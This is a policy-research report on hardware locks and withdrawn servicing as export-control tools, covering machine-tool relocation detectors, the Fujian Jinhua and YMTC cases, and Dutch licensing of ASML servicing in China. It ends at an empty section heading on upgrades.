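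### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

A machine tool cuts metal into precise shapes, usually under computer control. The same machine can make pump housings or missile parts, so governments restrict exports of the more accurate models. Some makers fit relocation detectors to prevent permitted buyers from later reselling the machine or moving it to another country.

Some Japanese machine tools have detectors that lock the machine if anyone moves it, and it won't restart until the maker issues a new code. Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting the detectors in 2001 to machines bound for Asian countries and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. Yamazaki Mazak, another Japanese maker, followed. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reported that Mazak's US president,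 Brian Papke, accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy such a machine.

Japan's trade ministry, METI, first encouraged the detectors by reducing paperwork. Its *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）* (2009) let the owner of a machine with a detector move it within the same country without asking the exporter first, as long as ownership and the right to use it stayed the same. In March 2014 the ministry made detectors compulsory for controlled machines exported to a dealer's stock ("stock sales") in a group of countries.

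Makers had mixed feelings about the rule. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), an industry committee asked the ministry to exempt seven places, including Taiwan and Singapore, and complained that Japanese makers already carried a heavier burden than their Western rivals. But the committee approved of one effect of the rule, that makers could now sell from stock in China and India, which the government would not have allowed without the lock.

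JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021) asked for more in return. It proposed that an unauthorised move shouldn't count as a breach of the customer's written assurances if the detector had locked the machine, because a locked machine can't cut anything and so poses no security risk. This assumes that nobody can defeat the lock.

Recent designs rely heavily on people. *Export Control*, from the German-Japanese machine tool maker DMG Mori, describes the company's procedure. Authorised staff register the machine's intended GPS position and name the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading on site, and the machine stays locked unless the two positions match.

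TMTS's *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), a Taiwanese specification, includes a lock that can engage even if nobody has moved the machine. Three to six months after delivery, the controller displays a QR code, which the customer scans with a phone. The maker checks the phone's location before issuing an unlocking code, and the machine locks if nobody enters that code within seven days. Since an owner could scan a picture of the QR code somewhere else, the specification also requires the maker or someone it trusts to go to the machine and enter the code there. Another version uses a sensor with its own battery to record movement while the machine is switched off, and only the maker can unlock the machine afterwards.

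The inconvenience falls mostly on honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a man who bought a Mori Seiki milling machine outright and then found he couldn't move it without the maker's code. The Japanese machine tool builders' association, JMTBA, asks owners in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) to consult the supplier even when they need to evacuate a machine from a disaster.

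### Machine tools in Russia since 2022

The war in Ukraine has not been a good test of these locks, because many of the machines in Russian arms plants probably never had one that could be triggered. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, reported in October 2025 that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. DMG Mori had made more of them than any other company. About 80% had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, which would leave around 280 that arrived later. A relocation detector would not lock a machine that a plant bought legally and never moved.

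Many newer arrivals probably had no lock either. In May 2023 DMG Mori said it would ask customers to install a system that could turn machines off if someone "removed or dismantled" them, according to *War Machine* (2024) by C4ADS, a US research group. C4ADS took Russia's continued imports of used machines as a sign that many makers were selling theirs without such systems. Ukraine's military intelligence has asked for mandatory GPS locks, United24 Media reports.

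Japan had the same problem with Tsugami, a Japanese machine tool maker. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reported that more than 300 Tsugami machines went missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 were traced to Russia. Tsugami couldn't disable the machines remotely and could only withhold servicing, so the Japanese government ordered it to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting the machines in Russia.

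Locks seem to deter some buyers. A Russian supplier told an undercover journalist that his company turned down orders for machines with location tracking, because the maker would see where they were going and refuse to activate them. Others pay specialists to disable the tracking, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* (2025). Nobody can calculate from these cases how often locks work, because investigators find the machines that reached a Russian plant but don't count those that locked in a warehouse or that buyers were afraid to order.

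Some supply routes avoid the machine maker. StateWatch found in 2026 that control systems from Siemens and Fanuc were still reaching Russian arms plants inside machines built in China. DMG MORI (2024) stated that it had lost control of its Ulyanovsk plant in February 2024, and that local employees had earlier sold 122 Russian-made machines without permission. StateWatch says the plant resumed production for the arms industry in 2024.

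Kamil Galeev, who founded the research firm Rhodus, thinks makers could do much more. In IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), he said that a huge number of them have real-time access to their equipment and often hold back the activation keys until the customer contacts them. He expects an attack on the software to be the critical moment for Russia's machine tools. But he said Russia could keep fighting for "quite a long time" if deliveries of machinery stopped, partly because Chinese machines would replace some Western ones. A fab cut off by ASML would have no substitute for EUV machines, which is probably the biggest difference between its position and Russia's.

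### What would carry over to a lithography machine

A relocation detector would be nearly useless against an army that seized a fab, because the army would run the EUV machines where they already are. The Taiwanese lock that requires a code after a few months is a better model, but ASML would have to check who controlled the building as well as where the machine was. It could do this by sending its own engineer, as DMG Mori does, and withholding the code if the engineer couldn't get in or seemed to be under duress.

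Regular authorisation is practical for EUV machines because there are so few of them. If each of the 314 machines in use needed a new authorisation every 30 days, ASML would have to issue about 3,800 a year, or between 10 and 11 a day. Its engineers already visit the fabs, and nobody could disguise a leading-edge fab as another kind of business. Machine-tool makers have far more customers, and their machines are resold in a large second-hand market where intermediaries can lie about the buyer.

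EUV machines also need more maintenance than trains or machine tools once they are unlocked. An ordinary workshop could maintain the Polish trains after Dragon Sector unlocked them, and Russian plants are still using machine tools delivered before 2022. A fab that defeated ASML's lock would still run short of ASML's parts, so it would gain only weeks of production, or months if it had stockpiled parts.

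Those weeks could still be worth a lot. A penalty of several thousand złoty a day, roughly a thousand euros, was enough to make SPS hire security researchers. By the earlier estimate, one idle EUV machine costs a fab €1.44 million a day. A fab could afford a far larger effort to break a lock, and its engineers already know the machines, which weakens ASML's leverage. ASML could surely build a stronger software lock than the one in the trains, but even that might not hold for years against a rich owner with physical access. It would hold for longer against an occupying army if the army had the money but not the engineers.

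False alarms would be much more expensive than they are with tractors. If a faulty lock stopped each machine once in ten years and ASML took a day to release it, a fab with 50 machines would have five stoppages a year and lose €7.2 million. Some triggers would be worse, such as the detectors JMTBA describes that stop a machine after strong vibration. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and a large one in April 2024 made TSMC evacuate some of its fabs. A vibration lock might have stopped many machines at once, when ASML's engineers were busiest.

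None of the documented locks depended on what the machine was making. The locks in the Polish trains came closest, since they reacted to who had serviced the train and which parts had been used. A lock that allowed a fab to make only compliant AI chips would need information about what the fab was making, which no relocation detector collects.

Customers are probably more likely to accept a lock if they know about it when they buy. Newag's alleged locks were secret and served its own repair business, and their discovery led to investigations and lawsuits. Japanese makers put a notice on the machine and have kept fitting detectors for more than two decades despite the complaints. ASML could more easily defend a lock that its contracts described or an export licence required. The fab would then have years to prepare for it, but could also negotiate grace periods and a way to appeal.

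The lock would have to be in place before the crisis. Tsugami could do nothing about machines it had already lost track of. ASML, however, could add a lock to machines it has already sold, but only while the fab still accepts its updates and lets its engineers in.

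## Fujian Jinhua and Yangtze Memory after their suppliers' engineers left

Equipment makers can withdraw support from a fab without locking its machines by recalling their engineers, and in China they have done so at a few days' notice. Engineers left Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit in 2018, when it was months away from making memory chips in volume, and its production stopped. They left Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in 2022, when it was already selling memory chips. YMTC kept producing them, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was the world's third-largest shipper of flash memory.

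Neither company used EUV machines, so these cases can't show how long a fab full of them could keep running without ASML. But they are rare examples of large fabs losing much of their servicing almost overnight. For Yangtze Memory, the US government also made the loss of support depend on what the fab produced.

### Jinhua, 2018 to 2026

Jinhua began in February 2016 as a state-backed project in Jinjiang, a city on China's southeast coast. It planned to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, but had no DRAM technology of its own, so it got the technology from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. Under their May 2016 agreement, according to SemiMedia's *UMC announces suspension of cooperation with Jinhua* (2018), UMC would provide the technology, Jinhua would pay for it and make the chips, and the two would jointly own the results.

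By October 2018 Jinhua was in trial production and had nearly finished its fab, which the South China Morning Post priced at $5.65 billion. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reported that Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, a twelfth of the planned 60,000. Most of the machines came from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*.

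On 29 October the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, effective the next day. Nobody may supply American goods or technology to a listed organisation without a licence. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) argued that Jinhua's new capacity probably relied on American technology and threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Micron, the largest US memory maker, had already accused Jinhua and UMC of stealing its trade secrets.

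Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Applied's employees left on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam recalled their engineers too. ASML is Dutch, but its engineers also left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Many of the engineers didn't tell their Jinhua colleagues they were leaving. On 31 October, UMC suspended its research and development for Jinhua.

The fab didn't stop immediately. In November Jinhua still planned to keep producing, the Beijing equipment maker NAURA was still delivering machines, and managers were looking for other suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Replacing UMC was harder. In January 2019, Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* relayed a report that UMC was moving about 140 of its 300 engineers off the project. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the Financial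 Times, reported that more than 200 had returned to Taiwan. *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang, 2019) reported that UMC had also idled the project's equipment at its own fab in Tainan and booked a cost of NT$700 million (about $23 million).

The Financial Times expected Jinhua's production to stop by March 2019, four to five months after the ban, because imported materials were running out. The fab evidently did stop at some point, since it later needed restarting. Jinhua is a poor test of losing servicing alone, because a fab without materials has to stop even if its machines work, and Jinhua was also losing the source of its chip technology.

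Jinhua's next known customer was Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which was also under US restrictions. In November 2022, Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* summarised a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart the fab, which was being converted to make logic chips, the kind that process data. Light Reading's *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?* linked the work to Huawei's telecom and car businesses. The number of wafers made under this arrangement isn't public.

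The criminal case against Jinhua failed long after its suppliers' engineers had left. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and helped the prosecutors. Micron and Jinhua dropped all their claims against each other in December 2023. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury, finding that prosecutors had failed to prove it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

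The acquittal didn't automatically lift the export ban, because Commerce had listed Jinhua as a national security risk and didn't need a conviction. In November 2024, DIGITIMES's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* described Jinhua as having "recently emerged from US sanctions" and as expanding in DDR4, an older type of DRAM. No clear public evidence shows that Commerce took it off the list, and the phrase may be a loose reference to the verdict. Either way, Jinhua hasn't caught up with its rival ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which is widely regarded in the industry as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM, according to Howard Liu's *Founded in 2016, CXMT is widely regarded as China’s only domestic DRAM* (May 2026).

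### The US rules of October 2022

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives even without power. Manufacturers stack NAND cells in layers, and more layers hold more data on the same area of silicon.

The layer count became legally important on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, issued a rule on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It restricted supplies and support to any fab in China that makes at least one of the following:

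- logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat, or chips made with a production process labelled 16/14 nm or smaller
- NAND memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring lines in the repeating pattern

Two separate limits applied to these fabs. The end-use limit, in force from 7 October, covered goods, software and technology that fall under US export law. Anyone who knew that such an item would help develop or produce chips at one of the fabs needed a licence to send it. This included spare parts, because BIS ruled out all exceptions, including the one in US export law for replacement parts.

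The limit on US persons, who include American citizens, green card holders and American companies, took effect on 12 October. They now needed a licence to service a machine at one of these fabs, even if the machine was outside US export law. They also needed one to ship such items there or help someone else do so. An American working for ASML could therefore break US law by repairing a Dutch machine in Wuhan without a licence, while a Dutch colleague doing the same repair might not.

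BIS based the limit on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. It argued that advanced chips help with weapons design, and that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes it hard for a supplier to tell where the chips will go. The rule therefore applied even if the supplier did not know what the chips were for.

BIS also said it would normally refuse these licences, but would judge applications case by case for fabs whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. It expected only 25 more licence applications a year from the end-use limit on fabs and makers of chipmaking equipment, and only five from the US-persons limit on shipments. This suggests that BIS thought most companies would stop supplying the fabs without applying for a licence.

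Suppliers had to find out what their customers made. BIS advised them to get a statement from the fab about its end use and to check it against whatever else they could learn. If they still didn't know whether the fab was over a threshold, they needed a licence anyway for chipmaking machines and the related materials, software and technology. This gave a fab below the thresholds a reason to be open about its products.

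A limit on NAND layers is about as easy to check as such a condition can be, because anyone who buys a finished chip can cut it open and count the layers under an electron microscope. The count can show that a company makes restricted memory, but not necessarily which of its fabs made the chip. The fab matters because BIS applied the limits to whole fabs. If a fab made any 128-layer NAND, suppliers also needed a licence to support its production of older chips.

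### What happened to YMTC

The equipment makers reacted within a week. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied, KLA and Lam had begun pulling staff from YMTC or were about to. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* cited a Wall Street Journal report that KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff and pausing upgrades to their machines. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China*, support for machines already in the fab and installation of new ones both stopped.

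Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, said on an investor call quoted in the South China Morning Post, "We have … ceased shipments and support as required". Lam expected the rules to cost it up to $2.5 billion of its 2023 revenue across China. Archer's statement makes the 2022 withdrawal better documented than the one from Jinhua, which the public knows about mostly from anonymous accounts.

ASML's response was more limited than in 2018. *Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, described an internal memo telling the company's American employees, including green card holders, not to serve customers in China directly or indirectly until further notice. ASML was still working out which fabs the rule covered. IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* reported that American employees of YMTC and other Chinese chip companies were resigning one after another.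 Commerce also added YMTC to the Entity List before the end of the year.

One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components. Good public figures for its output over the next two years are hard to find, so output may have slumped before growing again. *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (NewMaxx, 2026), a repost of a trade-press summary, gives YMTC more than 10% of world NAND shipments in the first quarter of 2025 and 13% in the third. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 14%, narrowly ahead of Japan's Kioxia and behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Notebookcheck.

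YMTC's technology also advanced. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that YMTC was mass-producing NAND with 267 layers, more than twice the layer count at which it lost American support, and was developing chips with more than 300.

YMTC's market share partly reflects a worldwide memory shortage caused by heavy spending on AI data centres. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Claims 13% of $46 Billion Global NAND Market* (2026) reports that YMTC's first-quarter revenue grew by nearly 445%. Most of that growth can't have come from selling more chips, as shipments in the following quarter were only 22% higher than a year earlier. Samsung had shifted capacity from NAND to DRAM, which left customers for other suppliers. YMTC had also been charging 10 to 20% less than its foreign rivals, and Chinese policy had raised demand for local chips, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand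 memory output amid global crunch*. YMTC ranks third by shipments but fifth by revenue, according to Caixin's *YMTC Overtakes Kioxia by Shipments to Rank No. 3* (2026).

Shipment figures can also overstate how many wafers the machines are processing. Analysts usually count NAND in bits, so a fab that moved from 128 layers to 267 could ship roughly twice as many bits from the same number of wafers. YMTC's rising share therefore doesn't prove that it had more machines running than in 2022. But the newer chips need taller stacks with deeper holes etched through them, so YMTC must have kept its most demanding machines working well or replaced them.

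YMTC is now expanding. Its two fabs in Wuhan make 200,000 wafers a month in total, according to Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. A third is due to open in late 2026 and would add 100,000 a month at full capacity, and YMTC plans two more of the same size. All three would bring its capacity to two and a half times the present level. YMTC may have lost some of the four years between the withdrawal and the third fab looking for other suppliers, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, since memory prices were very low in 2023.

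### Why the outcomes differed

A new fab needs its suppliers' engineers most while they are installing machines and tuning them to work together. When their suppliers left, Jinhua was still at this stage, with one pilot line, while YMTC already had settled production that its own staff could repeat. This probably explains much of the difference between the companies in the first few months, but it doesn't explain how YMTC went on to make much more advanced chips.

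UMC's departure seems about as important. Jinhua's process came from UMC, and so did many of the people who understood it. Jinhua had at one point planned to hire a third of its staff from Taiwan. It might have survived losing Applied's engineers if UMC's had stayed. YMTC had its own method, Xtacking, which makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers together. The American resignations must have hurt YMTC, but it had no outside partner that could take the whole process away.

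YMTC also had more time to prepare than Jinhua. Applied was still sending Jinhua components on 20 September 2018, less than six weeks before the ban. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities warned that YMTC's parent company and CXMT might be next. YMTC therefore had almost four years to stockpile parts, and Bloomberg's source indicates that it had some in stock.

The earlier failure model gives a rough estimate of how long stockpiled parts could keep a fab running. Suppose each American machine needs, on average, one part a year that only its maker can supply, which is an invented and rather low figure. Between October 2022 and mid-2026, each machine would need about 3.7 of these parts. With no spares, 2 or 3% of the machines would still be running at the end. With three spares for each machine, about half would be. A large stockpile could thus have kept many of YMTC's existing machines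 running, but it wouldn't have supplied the new ones needed for expansion.

Non-American makers were one source of support. When ASML left Jinhua in 2018, the fab lost support for its lithography machines as well as its American equipment. After the 2022 rules, only ASML's American staff had to stop servicing machines. Fortune (2024) reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China, which annoyed their American rivals. The Dutch and US governments have since restricted some of ASML's servicing there, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would go further and would cover YMTC.

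The Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American equipment makers substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies under US restrictions as US controls tightened. China's total spending with the five big equipment makers reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee didn't publish what YMTC alone spent on servicing, so YMTC may have benefited less than other Chinese fabs. It would be surprising, though, if one of China's largest chipmakers hadn't benefited at all.

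Some American support continued in China as well. TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reported that Applied had been forced to stop maintenance for some Chinese customers, costing it $400 million in revenue for its 2025 financial year. Applied must have been doing substantial maintenance in China more than two years after the 2022 rules, presumably for fabs below the thresholds. The Select Committee on the CCP also suspected that Lam had redirected some sales from restricted companies to newer ones standing in for them. The committee didn't allege that any maker had broken the law, and it is unclear whether any of these parts or machines ended up at YMTC.

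Chinese equipment is the other likely source. The committee put Chinese makers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, more than half of the equipment for that fab comes from Chinese suppliers, enough to meet an unwritten government requirement for new fabs. Jinhua could buy from NAURA in 2018, but it had far fewer Chinese machines to choose from.

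NAND suits this kind of substitution because adding layers depends mainly on depositing films and etching deep holes through them, which Chinese equipment makers do reasonably well, and less on printing ever finer patterns, where they are weakest. The committee concluded in 2025 that China had yet to produce a commercially viable DUV lithography machine, let alone an EUV one. This casts some doubt on the trade-press report reposted in *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* (NewMaxx, 2025) that YMTC would soon test a line built entirely with Chinese machines. The line might use older lithography, or "entirely" might be an exaggeration. A leading-edge fab that lost ASML could not switch to Chinese machines in this way.

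Both companies had state money, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the two cases. Jinhua's main backer was the Fujian government's investment arm, and the city assigned a vice-mayor to look after the project, but this support couldn't bring back UMC's engineers or secure American parts. By 2022 money was more useful because there were more Chinese machines to buy. The Select Committee on the CCP estimates that China's national chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, on top of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. YMTC is now turning to private investors too. TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026) reported that the Shanghai stock exchange accepted the application from YMTC's parent in August 2026 for a listing worth RMB 33 billion, or more than $4.5 billion.

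Later licences are the hardest cause to test, because the US government doesn't normally publish them. It granted some for the chipmaker SMIC after putting the company on the Entity List in 2020, but there is no public sign that it did the same for Jinhua or YMTC. If YMTC received licensed parts, Chinese and other non-American suppliers contributed less to its recovery than it appears.

### YMTC's choice to keep making restricted memory

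In October 2022 YMTC could in theory have kept its American servicing by going back to NAND with fewer than 128 layers. That would have meant giving up its best products while its rivals moved further ahead, and YMTC chose not to do it. This looks like evidence that a fab would rather lose servicing than let a foreign government decide what it makes.

But YMTC had only about two months to make that choice. Once Commerce put it on the Entity List, its American suppliers needed licences whatever it produced. Cutting the number of layers would no longer have brought their engineers back, so YMTC lost whatever reason it had to comply. It may well have refused even without the listing, given how much China wanted a memory industry of its own. Jinhua never had such an option, because its ban applied to the company from the start.

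## Servicing of ASML's immersion machines in China under export licences

ASML's Dutch and other non-American engineers could still service machines in China's advanced fabs after the American rules of October 2022. Over the next two years, the Dutch government began requiring licences for much of that work but did not end it. ASML still maintains immersion machines in China, apparently including some that print AI chips for Huawei, but it is allowed to make only limited upgrades. Chinese fabs have responded by finding others to do the upgrades, and a state-owned company has begun to build its own immersion machines.

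### How servicing came under licence

The Dutch controls first covered new machines. Since 1 September 2023, ASML has needed a licence to export its more advanced immersion models, from the NXT:2000i upward. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, reports that the Dutch authorities had partially revoked a licence for two of these models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

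Washington then turned to the machines already in China. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) described a US delegation due in the Netherlands in April. The Biden administration wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the controls took full effect that January.

By late August the Dutch seemed to have agreed to restrict servicing. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (Van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply parts for them would lapse at the end of the year. The United States had reportedly threatened to stop the servicing itself if the Netherlands and Japan didn't. It could have done so under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US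 export law to foreign goods that rely on American technology. Evertiq, a trade news site, expected the affected machines to become inoperable from 2025.

A week later the Dutch government announced a much milder measure, extending the licence requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from 7 September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change, because the company would now apply to the Dutch government for licences it had previously sought from the US government. ASML expected no effect on its finances.

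The announcement left people unsure about servicing, so the Dutch foreign ministry clarified the position a few days later. ASML needed a licence to send spare parts and software updates for any controlled machine, including those sold before the controls existed, according to a Reuters report carried by AJOT, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The ministry indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing.

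The trade minister, Reinette Klever, explained the legal basis to parliament on 4 October, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024). The Dutch rules cover servicing when it involves exporting parts, software or technology specially designed for the controlled machines, whereas the American limit on US persons depends on who does the work. An engineer who replaces an ordinary pump and passes on no controlled know-how may therefore not need a Dutch licence.

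Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reports that an investigation by the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur found that ASML had sold an essential component for chip machines to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The government responded that not all components require a licence.

### What ASML may still do

No public list shows which servicing licences the Dutch government has granted. Two members of parliament asked the minister, Klever, how many licences for parts were in force for machines in China and how many would expire that year. According to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), Klever refused to discuss individual licences and said the government was checking ASML's exports, not restricting them. Officials would judge each application by the goods, their stated use and the user.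 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister in May 2026, described the same case-by-case approach in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) and repeated that export control is not an export ban.

Ministers would probably have given these answers whether they were approving nearly every application or very few. But other evidence suggests that the licences Bloomberg wrote about did not simply lapse. In 2025 ASML announced a new repair centre in Beijing, which Feng's *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions* describes as a replacement for an older one. ASML would have had little reason to build it if it expected to lose most of its Chinese maintenance work. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act partly to end the servicing of installed machines, which would have been pointless if servicing had already stopped.

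IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. That would be roughly 10 to 16% of ASML's worldwide revenue from service and upgrades in 2025, although China bought 33% of its new machines that year. The limit on upgrades may explain part of this gap. Another part must come from China's lack of EUV machines, which cost far more to maintain, and from new machines still under warranty.

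The best account of the licence terms is *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Financial Times investigation. ASML can provide basic maintenance and support to keep immersion machines running, but it cannot carry out upgrades that would improve their performance beyond narrow limits. Figures for those limits are hard to find.

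A Dutch export licence doesn't guarantee that ASML can repair a machine in China. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most machines there but can't use US-origin spare parts that fall under export control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). If one of those parts fails, ASML also needs the US government's permission, or a substitute from elsewhere.

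### How many machines are affected

Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from about 300 to about 1,400, mostly because they count different things. The larger figure comes from Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, who said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 machines there by the end of that year. This figure includes metrology machines, which measure wafers, and every generation of DUV lithography machine. The total must be well above 1,400 by now, since China was ASML's largest market in 2024.

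The figure of 600 machines in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* was a mistake. According to a correction now under the headline, 600 was the number of DUV machines ASML hoped to be able to build each year for the whole world.

IO+ put the number of DUV machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300 in October 2026. That count must be limited to immersion machines, or nearly so, because the total for all DUV machines would be far higher.

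Sales figures support a fleet of about that size. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines, again presumably immersion machines, between 2021 and 2024. More than a third of them probably arrived in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that a majority went to China, which means at least 65.

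China's purchases for 2025 have to be estimated. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines that year. Of its revenue from new machines, 48% came from EUV machines, which China can't buy, and 33% came from China. China must therefore have bought about 63% of the non-EUV machines by value (33 divided by 52). If its share of immersion machines was the same, it bought about 83. Adding these to the 180 gives about 263, not counting machines delivered before 2021 or during 2026. With those included, the fleet is probably about 300 to 350 machines.

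The Dutch licences don't cover immersion models older than the NXT:1970i or ordinary "dry" DUV machines, which print without the film of water and make up much of the 1,400. The Dutch government therefore controls parts and software for a few hundred machines, and most Chinese fabs that make older kinds of chips can get ASML's help without a Dutch licence.

### Why upkeep matters more when a fab prints AI chips this way

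China's best chips depend on these few hundred machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses them to produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

SMIC reaches these dimensions with a form of multipatterning called self-aligned quadruple patterning. An immersion machine first prints a set of parallel lines. The fab deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. Repeating the process turns the two walls into four. With the k₁ value of 0.3 used earlier, the finest lines that an immersion machine can print in one exposure repeat every 86 nm (a 43 nm line and a 43 nm gap). After two rounds of doubling, they repeat about every 21 nm.

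This is finer than SMIC needs. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* points out that the tightest wiring in TSMC's 5 nm process repeats every 28 nm, so a fab could make it without EUV. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" label generations of chips and don't measure any part of them.) SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips without EUV, but the AI Futures Project says it has yet to reach a workable yield.

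To turn long parallel lines into a circuit, the fab has to cut them in the right places, which takes further exposures, and each cut has to land on the correct line. Overlay is how accurately an exposure lines up with the patterns already on the wafer. If lines repeat every 21 nm, a cut more than about 5 nm off will start to damage the next line. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML's current flagship immersion machines achieve an overlay of 2.5 nm, which leaves only a few nanometres for all other sources of error.

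Wear uses up that allowance because an ageing wafer stage positions the wafer less accurately, vibrates more and drifts as its temperature changes. This might make no noticeable difference at a fab making simple chips for cars, but it would lower the yield at a fab making AI chips.

The number of exposures makes the problem worse. By one published comparison, cited by Tom's Hardware, making 7 nm chips with DUV alone takes about 19 multipatterning masks for the transistors and the first two layers of wiring. A version that uses EUV takes about 10. Suppose that each mask has the same chance of being aligned well enough not to ruin a given chip, and that one misaligned mask is enough to ruin it. These percentages are invented to show the effect:

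| Chance that each mask is aligned well enough | Good chips with 10 masks | Good chips with 19 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 90% | 83% |
| 98% | 82% | 68% |

When machines slip from 99% to 98%, the fab with EUV loses 9 good chips in every 100, and the fab without it loses 14 or 15.

SMIC's yields already seem to be poor. SemiAnalysis has estimated its 7 nm defect density at about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around twice that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. In the simplest model of yield, the share of chips with no defects is

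Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the defect density and A is the area of the chip. For a large AI chip of 6 square centimetres, this gives 43% for SMIC and 66% for a fab with half as many defects. Real yields would be somewhat better, because chipmakers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.

A fab can tolerate this if its customer has no other supplier. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed an assessment that China could still make enough chips with multipatterning to narrow its gap with the United States in computing power. Any improvement in overlay would then directly increase the output of AI chips, which explains why Chinese fabs want the upgrades ASML isn't allowed to sell them.

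### Upgrades without ASML

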